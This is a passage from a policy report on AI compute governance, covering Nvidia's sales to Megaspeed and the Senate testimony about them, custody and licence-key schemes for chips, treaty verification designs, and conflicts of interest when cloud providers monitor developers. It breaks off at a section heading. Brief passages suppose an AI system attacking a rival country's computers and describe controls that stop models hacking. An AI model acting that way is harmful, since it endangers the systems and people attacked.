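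Huang told the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had investigated its shipments to Megaspeed, but that Megaspeed had blocked some of the inspections. Chips usually reach a data centre already mounted in computers, which may stay in their boxes for weeks or months. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes Huang as saying Nvidia came to think that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, then stopped sales to Megaspeed.

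This account is hard to reconcile with Huang's earlier statements. In November 2025, five months after Nvidia cut Megaspeed off, he told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion". In the autumn of 2026 he defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one". Read literally, "deployments" might mean only the chips that Megaspeed had installed, not those still in boxes, but few listeners would have understood it that way.

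*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the committee, accusing Huang of lying. She said Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in data centres and in a project in Shanghai. Huang answered that his statements had been truthful and that Nvidia's investigations at the time had given it no reason to believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. He accepted that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the problem lay with "our customers' customers' customer". He said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed and was still investigating.

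The US government added Megaspeed to its Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Companies on the list need a licence for American technology, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refuses. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that BIS cited a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other companies would be involved in diversion. One of the six is a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denies diverting restricted chips.

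There was some doubt about how much the listing added. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* that BIS had left out a footnote it uses to cover goods made abroad. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so the listing might not cover them. A BIS spokesman quoted in Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* rejected this reading and said that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever it was made. Tom's Hardware thought a separate worldwide rule on advanced chips already closed most of the gap.

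### What Nvidia knew and what it could lose

Nvidia had at least two warnings about Megaspeed by June 2025. The government had asked about the company in particular, and Megaspeed had kept inspectors away from some of its boxes. Neither proves diversion, since an honest operator might object to outsiders opening expensive equipment, but together they were reason enough to stop shipments. Nvidia did stop them, so its monitoring achieved something, but it reported the result badly. Huang told the public that there was no diversion, although a monitor that has been refused access to part of a site can say only that it was unable to verify the chips there.

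It is less clear who at Nvidia knew what. Huang testified that he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports. He couldn't recall when he heard about the no-sell decision, and said he had learned the details behind it only that week. Lawmakers said Huang had portrayed Teter as responsible for export compliance, while Teter told them he was not in charge of it. This is a serious weakness in a firm that proposes to monitor its customers, because an inspector needs to know who has the authority to act on a failed inspection.

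The $4.6 billion figure probably overstates what Nvidia would have lost by giving up the sales. Some of that money went to server makers rather than Nvidia. Nvidia's chips were also in short supply, which is why preferred access is worth having, so it could probably sell to someone else whatever Megaspeed did not buy. Cutting off one customer costs little when chips are scarce, but it would cost much more in a slump, when there might be no other buyer.

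Nvidia had more to lose from admitting that diversion was common. It was lobbying against new restrictions on its sales, and evidence of smuggling was the best argument for them. Eastland reports that in 2025 Nvidia led a successful effort to remove another export measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill. Announcing that Megaspeed had refused inspection would have weakened Nvidia's case in Congress. Quietly deciding not to sell to a suspect customer stopped Nvidia's shipments to it without doing so.

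Export law gave Nvidia another reason not to inspect its customers too closely. In a letter of 1 June 2026, Warren reminded the company that ignoring a red flag can count as knowledge of a violation, and that wilful blindness can increase the penalty (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). But a seller that never visits a customer's site may never see a red flag there. Each inspection gives the seller a chance to catch a smuggler but also exposes it to a new legal risk. A duty to inspect would remove the legal advantage of not visiting.

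The Chip Security Act would deal with part of this by making exporters report credible evidence of diversion. A few unopened boxes might not count as credible evidence. Nvidia still says it has no proof against Megaspeed, so it could have argued that it had nothing to report. BIS could avoid this argument by requiring sellers to report every refused or incomplete inspection, whatever they think the reason is.

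Nvidia's treatment of its larger partners is a better test of its willingness to act. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a major American server maker, and two other people linked to the company with conspiring to send about $510 million worth of servers to China. Warren complained in her letter that Nvidia still listed Supermicro as a partner. The charges are allegations against individuals, and Nvidia may have good reasons to keep working with the company. But Nvidia relies on server makers to get its chips to customers, and one of them would be much harder to replace than a cloud company in Singapore.

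### Who checked Nvidia

Nvidia decided for itself when to inspect Megaspeed and what to say about it. Its board was the obvious internal check on those decisions. In her June letter, Warren asked whether the board's audit committee had examined how Nvidia monitored its products after sale, whether it had ever brought in outside auditors, and what records supported the claim that there was no diversion. Huang also had a conflict of interest, a personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive. He did not report it to the board or the government, so the directors could not guard against any effect it had. He denies giving her sensitive information.

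Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after the White House intervened. The board has since set up a committee on export controls. Nvidia's position with the government also complicates external oversight. Democratic lawmakers have opened an inquiry into whether the company influenced the Commerce Department's investigation, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas about chip smuggling. A person familiar with the matter told NPR that the company was cooperating and was not a target, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

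Singapore's investigation shows how hard it is for an outsider to reconstruct the count afterwards. Its police and customs began looking into Megaspeed and other companies in February 2025. CNA's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore* (2026) reports that companies under investigation had exported servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and that police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere. Police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over the company's declarations, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. The investigation of the company continues. Singapore asked Supermicro for information but got only limited cooperation. It also asked the US government for information, and "not all of it was forthcoming", Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in The Straits Times' *S’pore working with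 US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

A back-check, in which an independent inspector repeats a sample of the monitor's work, would need far less effort than a full investigation. Assume that each chip cost $35,000, including its share of the server. Megaspeed's reported purchases would then come to about 130,000 chips, or some 16,000 servers with eight chips each. An inspector wouldn't have to open 16,000 boxes. If 5 per cent of the servers were missing, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them with a probability of

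1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

The inspector would take serial numbers from the sellers' records, choose 60 at random and ask to see those machines at once. This works only if the inspector makes the choice, because if Megaspeed could have kept certain boxes closed, it could have kept any missing servers out of the sample, and 60 successful checks would have proved very little. The inspector would also need permission to enter. BIS's visit to Megaspeed in June 2025 was voluntary, according to CNA, and much of the equipment under investigation had gone on to Malaysia, where American and Singaporean officials cannot require anyone to open a box.

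## Holding chips in custody for a government or a treaty

Nvidia could not finish inspecting Megaspeed because Megaspeed held the hardware. Under custody, someone else would hold the chips or the means of running them, so the party under suspicion would never have sole control of them. The United States has a loose arrangement of this kind for American chips in the Gulf, and researchers have designed much stricter ones for a treaty between rival states.

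### Title, building, power, software and keys

The table takes five things a custodian might hold and assumes each time that the chips' user controls all the others.

| What the custodian holds | What it can prevent | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Legal title | A lawful sale, or a loan secured on the chips | Run anything, or move the chips in breach of contract |
| The building | Removal of the chips and tampering with them | Run anything over the network |
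| Power and network | All use of the chips at that site | Take the chips elsewhere |
| Administrator rights | Particular jobs or accounts | Wipe the machines and install other software |
| Licence keys | Use of the chips anywhere, once the current licence expires | Run anything the licence allows until then, or try to break the lock |

Legal ownership is a weak safeguard while the chips are running, but if the user's business fails, creditors can't sell chips that belong to the custodian. The custodian can also sue for their return, though a foreign court may be slow to help.

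A custodian that controls only the building and its power supply can shut everything down, but it needs administrator rights to stop a single training run. Anyone who can physically reach the machines can usually replace the software an administrator relies on, so administrator rights are worth much more to a custodian that also guards the building.

Only a licence key could limit the use of a chip after somebody had moved or seized it. The chip would not work without a recent, signed permission from the key holder. The AI chips now on sale don't require such permission. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, predicts that new mechanisms inside the chip would take years to spread and might need the cooperation of Nvidia and Huawei. A lock on a whole rack would be quicker to build, but the owner might move the chips to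 another rack.

The custodian must also decide how long each licence lasts. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day. If the custodian discovers a breach just after issuing a 30-day licence, the user can still perform about 10²⁵ operations before the chips stop. Daily licences would cut that to a thirtieth, but a fault in the custodian's licensing computer could then halt an honest user's work within a day.

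### When two parties must agree

Colocation already splits control to some extent, since the developer's jobs run only while both it and its landlord are willing.

Licence keys allow a more exact split of control. Suppose a chip accepts only licences signed with a certain secret key. One party could receive a random number and the other the key minus that number. The two numbers add up to the key, but neither is useful alone. In a working system the two parties would sign jointly without putting the key together, since anyone who saw the whole key could copy it.

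If both parties have to agree before the chips run, either can stop them by doing nothing. Two governments that shared control this way would each have a veto over part of the other's AI industry. Harack and colleagues compare this to nuclear deterrence, in which each side accepts that it is vulnerable to the other. But a government could withhold licences during a tariff dispute and claim that safety was the reason.

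Adding more key holders makes it harder for one government to misuse its position, but also makes the system more fragile if all of them have to agree. With five keys in five places, the destruction of any one would end all future licences. Even without an attack, if each holder were unreachable 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would be available only

0.98⁵ ≈ 90 per cent of the time.

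If any three of the five holders were enough, the system would fail less than once in 10,000 attempts. But three holders could then license a training run that the other two opposed, and rival states would be unlikely to accept that. The two rivals might instead require that both of them and at least one neutral holder consent.

### American chips in the Gulf

In November 2025 the US government allowed G42, an AI company backed by the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that BIS was still discussing these requirements with the companies when the department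 announced the approvals.

BIS went much further for the UAE in July 2026. Its new rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), allows UAE government agencies, G42, G42's cloud company Core42 and a list of AI companies headquartered in the United States to receive advanced chips without a licence. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) counts eight American companies on the list, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, Amazon and xAI. Sellers still need a licence to supply any other company in the UAE.

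An American cloud company running chips in Abu Dhabi is the closest to a custodian in this arrangement. It owns or leases the chips, has the administrator rights and is subject to American courts. G42 is more like an ordinary buyer. Once G42 has its chips, the US government depends on G42's promises and its wish to buy more.

BIS carries out the inspections. It has an export control officer in the UAE and works with the Emirati authorities, but its published explanation of the July rule doesn't describe regular inspections of data centres. The requirements from 2025 may be stricter. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) argued in January that making the 2025 requirements public should be part of a clearer plan for exports to the Gulf. Unless outsiders can see those requirements, they can't judge whether anyone counts the chips or checks who is using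 them.

An operator that broke the conditions could lose its approval and face the usual penalties under export law. Approval does not override BIS's restrictions on particular uses and users, so G42 would apparently still need a licence to give Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of 758 H100s. These measures do not disable or recover chips that have already arrived.

The November 2026 rule on remote access kept the UAE's exception for approved organisations. It also ended the Data Center Validated End-User programme, which let BIS approve data centre operators in advance, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

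Washington's strongest hold over G42 is the expiry date on the company's approval. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* explains that the approval of G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The two must either become US companies or apply to keep their status by then. BIS has not defined "US company" for this purpose. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) suggests it could mean incorporating in an American state, selling a majority stake, or putting the most sensitive operations under a separate American-controlled board. Export-control specialists told the outlet they had never seen such a condition.

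If G42 became an American company, the US government would have a custodian under the jurisdiction of its own courts. But G42 offers its customers "sovereign AI", meaning computing power that stays under their own legal and political control. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would ruin the core of that offer, "we are not subject to US laws".

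The threat to withdraw approval may not be very credible either. Microsoft is an investor in G42, and the UAE has put money into Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. The political economist June Park expects Abu Dhabi to keep its present status rather than restructure the company. BIS also justified the July rule partly by citing the UAE's help in the war with Iran, so future renewals might depend as much on diplomacy as on how well G42 guards its chips.

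Chips held abroad are also exposed to war, and American ownership and careful security procedures do not protect a building from bombardment. In March 2026, wartime attacks hit two AWS facilities in the UAE, and in September AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of its zones there.

### A treaty limit of 16 chips

The Gulf arrangement works, as far as it does, because one side controls the supply of chips. Two rival states that each had their own chips would need a more symmetrical arrangement.

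The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, has proposed an international agreement under which each member would gather its AI chips into a smaller number of declared data centres. Monitors would check that the owners used the chips only for permitted work. An unmonitored site could have no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, or two ordinary eight-chip servers, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. This limit is about 2% of BIS's threshold for remote access.

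One objection is that the limit is needlessly strict. The largest training runs have used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At half their peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would need

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (0.5 × 16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or nearly 2,000 years. Since runs of that size have not caused a catastrophe, the objection continues, a treaty could safely allow sites with 64 chips. Even with algorithms ten times as efficient, such a site would take about 50 years to match one of those runs.

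MIRI uses a different threshold: its proposed agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s could reach that total in about four years, or two if they used 8-bit numbers. A site with 64 chips would need only six to twelve months. The larger limit also wouldn't stay safe for 50 years if algorithms kept improving, since they have become far more than ten times as efficient over the past 50. The disagreement over how many chips to allow is therefore mostly about which models are dangerous.

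A more serious weakness is that small sites can work together. One hundred sites with 16 H100s each would cost about $50 million and could reach 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks if the slow connections between them didn't delay training. In practice they would, but developers have already trained models over the internet. A treaty would have to forbid such cooperation and give somebody a way to detect it.

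Enforcement would also depend on knowing where nearly all the chips are. If 1 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 went missing, they could fill 12,500 sites of the permitted size or one large secret data centre. The size limit would also affect honest users. A university department with three eight-chip servers would have to give one up or move its work to a monitored centre.

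### Checking a rival without trusting its chips

Monitors inside a declared data centre would have to establish what the chips are doing without learning the owner's secrets. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, sets out a way to do this. The state that owns the hardware is the prover, and its rival, which wants evidence, is the verifier. The system would work as follows:

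1. The parties fit taps to the network cables of the prover's AI servers.
2. The taps turn the traffic into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the original data. The verifier gets only the hashes, and the prover keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
4. The prover puts that data into a set of computers with no connection to the outside. If the data doesn't match the hash, the prover has changed or lost it.
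5. Those computers check whether the work was allowed, partly by running it again, and release an answer in a form agreed beforehand.

The prover's data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. The two sides don't have to agree on a chip they both trust, because each can use its own processors to repeat the important calculations and compare the results. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple ones, such as a splitter that copies the light in a fibre. These parts contain no programmable logic, and inspectors can take them apart.

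The site still needs physical security, and Cankaya assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards will monitor who enters and which machines they touch, and that inspectors will examine samples of the equipment. The prover could insist that inspectors come from different backgrounds and watch one another, in case the verifier has recruited one of them to steal secrets.

The system doesn't have to catch every violation. A state that wants to cheat without being caught has to succeed every time, so the verifier can rely on random samples. Suppose it checks one job in every thousand and the prover hides 5,000 forbidden ones. If the check always recognises a forbidden job, the verifier will find at least one with a probability of

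1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 per cent.

With only 100 forbidden jobs, the probability falls to about 10 per cent. The sampling would therefore deter a large covert programme much better than it would deter a handful of misuses, some of which could be serious.

Errors are a harder problem than the low sampling rate. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day. If it screened three million, and one in a million failed because of a software fault or a stray particle flipping a bit, the verifier would find three suspicious results a day even if nobody cheated. Accusing the prover each time would wreck the agreement, but ignoring the results would let a cheater pass off violations as errors. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for common faults first, and to agree on steps for disclosing more when they can't explain a result.

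Cankaya aims to add the equipment to existing data centres within weeks or months, using parts already on the market. The target is to keep its cost below 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent. Cankaya presents the paper as a draft for specialists to criticise. The design does not cover secret data centres. Checks on chips' locations could help find them, but a government that distrusts the chip maker would also distrust its location reports.

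### A data centre for two rivals

In Cankaya's design, the prover takes its data to computers on its own site. Harack and colleagues instead propose checking it in a separate data centre that the prover and verifier would build, maintain and secure together. The prover would bring in its data and show that it matched the earlier hashes, the verifier would bring in its secret tests, and only the results would come out. The centre would then delete the data. In normal operation, nothing could enter or leave without both sides' consent.

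The host country would have an advantage over both parties. It could monitor signals leaving the site, control which people and equipment could reach it, and as a last resort take it by force, as a state can storm a foreign embassy despite its guards. Harack and colleagues therefore favour a neutral host. They also suggest that each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the centre's memory without asking the other, even though starting a computation would require both.

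Rivals could also put some of their main AI chips in neutral data centres. A state that left the agreement would lose the use of those chips, so its promise to stay would be more believable. The two sides could begin with a few chips and add more at the same pace.

Military chips are harder to include because armies don't want rivals to know where the chips are. Harack and colleagues suggest inspecting them at a shared facility and sealing them in a shipping container, which the owner could take anywhere. Sensors inside would keep reporting that nobody had opened it, and the owner would have to bring it back if the reports stopped. A verifier might still find the container by setting off a small earthquake and timing when the sensors detected it. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative.

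They are more optimistic about ordinary data centres, where they think a few years of serious effort could make it possible to verify compliance with rules on AI training and use. But no publicly known method would keep a shared data centre secure against the most capable states. Construction could start now, but the security problem might be impossible to solve.

### Whether a company can be the custodian

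A company can hold chips for its own government, or for a customer that trusts that government. A rival state has good reason to refuse the company as custodian, because the company's home government can give it legal orders, some of them secret. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which each state and all its domestic companies act together to cheat or spy. Under that assumption, a hyperscaler's good reputation would not reassure a rival state.

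China has already shown this distrust of Nvidia. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned the company to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any, but that is hard to prove because, as Harack and colleagues note, nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Researchers have shown that a factory could plant a weakness by changing only the impurities in the silicon, which leaves no added component for an inspector to find. Arms-control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that nuclear rivals could both trust, and have managed only very simple devices.

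The distrust also affects the choice of technology. One of the two methods in the Oxford report relies on confidential computing, so the verifier would have to trust the company that designed the chips. China would be unlikely to accept Nvidia's attestation about an American data centre, and the United States would probably treat Huawei's the same way. The other method, which uses network taps, would take more work to develop but require less trust in either company.

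A national company such as Microsoft or Alibaba could host monitored chips by continuing to run its own data centres with the other state's inspectors and instruments inside. The companies have the staff and the buildings, and neither country would have to send its chips abroad. Everyday maintenance would be awkward, because AI chips fail often and an inspector might have to be present whenever an engineer replaced one. The host government could also expel the inspectors at any time, so the arrangement could warn the other state of a breach but could not prevent it.

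Britain tried something similar with Huawei's telecoms equipment. Vetted staff examined the company's code at a special centre, overseen by a board that reported to the government. Britain still decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks. Inspection had given officials a good view of the code but could not settle their wider doubts about depending on a Chinese supplier.

A joint operator, with staff from both states, could prevent misuse as well as report it, since neither side could start the machines alone. It would also be prone to deadlock, and each state would have to let its rival's staff work beside its most sensitive systems. That seems tolerable in a small centre used only for checking, but much less so in the data centres that run a country's commercial AI. The operator would also have to be registered somewhere, whatever its corporate form.

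An international body has the best claim to neutrality, and becomes more useful as more states join. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether such a body is desirable. Its members would have to see enough of its work to trust it, without learning each other's secrets through it. The body could inspect data centres directly, or only assess how well national regulators inspect them. International bodies already do the latter in civil aviation. States under inspection would probably prefer their own regulator, which would better protect their secrets, while states seeking evidence would want direct inspection because it would give them more information.

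The most plausible arrangement for the United States and China is to leave the large data centres with national companies, fit them with instruments that each side can check for itself, and jointly run a small verification centre on neutral ground. The companies' own records could help explain a suspicious result, but neither government would accept them as proof.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

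The United States and China are a long way from negotiating anything like this. In September 2026 they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to their statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Washington called the subject "super intelligence", while Beijing called it AI.

Before the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He later said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control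 of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

These announcements do not require either country to declare its data centres or admit inspectors, and they give cloud providers and chip makers no role. The incident channel could eventually create a modest one for providers. If an AI system in one country attacked computers in the other, the provider's logs might show which customer's machines it ran on and when they stopped. A government would still have to decide whether to share those logs with its rival.

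Custody would require much more of the US and Chinese governments. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety. BIS had released its remote-access rule three days earlier.

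## Separate subsidiaries, trustees and internal firewalls

A rival state may refuse a hyperscaler as monitor because of the government behind it, while a developer has a commercial reason to object. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, compete with them and own shares in them. Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, describes the three as supplying, buying from, competing with and investing in their own cloud customers. Outsiders might more readily believe the results of one of these companies monitoring a developer if the monitoring were separate from the rest of its business. The separation could range from a compliance office inside the company to a break-up.

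### Shares in the companies under watch

By September 2025, according to Ramzanali, Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI and Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic. Google's parent, Alphabet, had put at least $2 billion into Anthropic and held 14 per cent of it. In October 2025, OpenAI's restructuring converted Microsoft's claim on its profits into a stake of about 27 per cent. In November, Microsoft also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have sold more shares since, so the 14 and 27 per cent stakes have probably shrunk, although the shares have become more valuable.

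Suppose a cloud provider owns 14 per cent of a developer worth $500 billion. It discovers a training run that the developer should have declared, and expects that a report would delay the next model and lower the developer's value by 2 per cent. The report would cost the provider

0.14 × 0.02 × $500 billion = $1.4 billion

on its shares alone, and it might lose rent as well.

A provider that competes with its customers may also be tempted to use what it learns about them to its own advantage. If Anthropic rented 100,000 H100s from Google for 90 days, Google could work out from the bill that the next Claude model might have used up to about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It would know this before the model came out and could time a Gemini release or set its prices accordingly. As a monitor, Google might also be able to ask what the run was for.

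There is some evidence that cloud companies favour their partners. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, found that hyperscalers gave better prices to business partners, especially AI companies they had invested in, and that one had put a start-up behind a large AI partner in the queue for scarce chips. Cloud customers have long complained that Amazon copies their products, though complaints from competitors are weaker evidence than an agency's findings.

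Google both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, so as a monitor it would be tempted to be too lenient as well as too harsh, and one temptation doesn't remove the other. It could send a regulator a reassuring report about Anthropic and still use what it had learned to help its own researchers.

Smaller providers have similar ties. Ramzanali lists Nvidia and OpenAI among the investors in CoreWeave, so OpenAI owns part of a company that might have to monitor it. Nvidia also owns part of Nebius, an Amsterdam-based neocloud whose chip locations it would check under its new rule for neoclouds outside the United States. The Straits Times' *Nvidia forms board committee to oversee national security, export controls* cites estimates that Nvidia has more than half a trillion dollars of commitments in guarantees for chip purchases, data-centre leases and equity investments. Nvidia could therefore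 lose much more than one sale if a customer failed.

### Degrees of separation

The table lists five arrangements, starting with the one that separates the monitor least from the parent company.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the people in charge | Who sees customers' records | Who can dismiss the monitor | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal compliance office | The chief executive or the board | Compliance staff, and executives who insist | The chief executive or the board | Management overrules it |
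| Outside audit and a board committee | The company's directors, who also choose the auditor | Compliance staff, and the auditor on request | The directors | The auditor sees only what the company shows it |
| Ring-fenced subsidiary | The parent, as shareholder | The subsidiary's staff | The parent, by replacing the directors | The parent keeps control through software or budgets |
| Independent trustee | The trustee's own owners | The trustee, and the provider with its permission | The provider, when the contract ends, unless a law prevents it | The provider withdraws the product |
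| Structural separation | The cloud company's own shareholders | The cloud company | Its board, or a regulator | It still depends on its largest customers |

### Firewalls and Nvidia's compliance office

An internal firewall is a set of rules and access controls that keeps one department's information from another. Banks use them so that staff who advise on a takeover can't tip off the bank's traders. At Google, the monitoring staff could keep their records in a database that logs every search and that the Gemini team can't open. This is cheap and directly addresses the misuse of a rival's data. But Google would still own shares in Anthropic, and the monitoring staff would still work for a company that loses money when they report a problem.

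Their independence would then depend on whom they report to, and Nvidia changed its plans for those reporting lines within a fortnight. On 17 November 2026, five days after Jensen Huang resigned, Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls. The teams for both subjects were to report to this committee and, for daily business, to the interim chief executive, Colette Kress. On 23 November Nvidia reinstated Huang and said it would hire a chief compliance officer, who would report to a different board committee. A week later it announced that the officer would report to Huang and the full board instead. The Straits Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns* adds that a chief security officer and a new vice-president for intelligence will also report to Huang.

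Nvidia did not explain the change. Adrian Balfour, the founder of the advisory firm Envorso, told The Straits Times that compliance officers commonly report to both the chief executive and the board, and that what matters is which of them can hire, dismiss and pay the officer. If Huang sets the officer's pay, the officer has to risk annoying him to stop a large sale. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the new vice-president's team will assess the security risks of Nvidia's customers. The team has the same difficulty, because its head will report to the executive with the most to gain from selling to those customers.

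The board reinstated Huang before a committee of independent directors had finished investigating whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang* quotes President Trump as saying that he had persuaded the directors. A compliance officer might reasonably doubt that this board would side with them against Huang.

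Nvidia describes the members of its export-control committee as independent. Business Today's *Aarti Shah, Ian Buck, Colette Kress among Nvidia's 10 board members* notes that one of them, Stephen Neal, is senior counsel at Cooley, Nvidia's long-time law firm. The chair, Suzanne Nora Johnson, joined the board only in July 2026 and has fewer old ties to the company. The firm James Drury Partners ranked Nvidia's board 609th among more than 650 companies in an annual assessment, though a general ranking is weak evidence of how well a new committee will work.

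Internal offices can be effective. Nvidia's general counsel, for example, stopped sales to Megaspeed. But outsiders can seldom tell whether management listened to such an office or overruled it. KIOS reports that Representative Brian Mast, after hearing the general counsel's evidence in private, said Nvidia's controls had probably been those of a video-game chip company. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that Nvidia already had a global team looking for red flags, and that he had come to see that "no company alone can stop smuggling". That is a good reason to have someone outside the company check the team's work.

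### The White House accord

In September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes an outside check. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its main clauses. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking into other systems.
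2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. It also covers companies' own models, not their customers' use of compute. Google did not promise to monitor the developers that rent from its cloud, and Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

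The same layers could still work for a cloud provider's monitoring unit. An auditor could read the search log to see whether anyone from the provider's AI laboratory had looked up a rival. The auditor could also repeat the unit's work on a random sample of alerts and ask why the unit had closed each one. This second check would be especially useful for alerts about developers in which the provider owns shares.

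Under the accord, however, each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government appoints no auditor and that there is no common testing method, although the companies will meet to agree on standards. The auditor's findings go to the company's board, and the published clauses do not require anyone to send them to the government or customers. A company that dislikes an auditor's conclusions could hire a more lenient auditor the following year.

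Nvidia's reorganisation shows how easily a company can undo a voluntary arrangement. In September it signed an accord under which control teams report to an independent board committee. By the end of November it had dropped its plan for a compliance chief who would report to a committee. This did not break the accord, which doesn't cover export compliance, but no outsider had the power to object. An auditor would be harder to sideline if a regulator had to approve its dismissal, or if the developers being monitored could help choose it. The accord's signatories accepted that it might later make sense to write their commitments into law.

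### Amazon's European subsidiary

A ring-fenced subsidiary is a separate company with its own directors, accounts and staff, and with limits on what its parent can take or learn from it. The big cloud businesses already have some features of one. Ramzanali notes that the heads of AWS and Google Cloud are titled chief executive and that their parent companies report cloud revenue separately. But AWS brought in about 60 per cent of Amazon's operating income in the year to March 2025, so Amazon is unlikely to let it run independently.

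In January 2026 Amazon opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which has a stricter form of separation. It runs from data centres in the German state of Brandenburg, where Amazon plans to invest €7.8 billion by 2040. Amazon set up a German holding company and German subsidiaries, all run by EU citizens. German law requires the managers to act in the interests of their own company. An advisory board includes at least one member from outside Amazon.

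The technical separation goes further than the legal one. The European cloud has its own accounts, billing and identity systems, and Amazon designed it to keep running if it loses contact with the rest of AWS. Some staff in Europe hold a copy of the source code so they could maintain the service if the United States cut off support.

This separation makes it much harder for an engineer in Seattle to reach a European customer's data by accident or on a manager's whim. It is also less convenient for customers, who have to open separate accounts. The service began with about 90 products, while AWS offers more than 200 elsewhere.

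Amazon still owns the whole business, and most of the software comes from the American parent. Amazon could replace the German managers if it disagreed with them, though they would have to obey German law while in office. A US court might also decide that Amazon controls the subsidiary's data and order Amazon to hand some over. Amazon says its servers give its own staff no way to read what customers are running, a protection that would remain even if the legal protection failed.

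A similar subsidiary could hold the monitoring records on Anthropic and keep them from Amazon's own AI teams. That would probably be enough to protect Anthropic's secrets. It would do less to prevent leniency, because Amazon would own the subsidiary and would still lose money if its stake in Anthropic fell in value.

### Microsoft's German trustee

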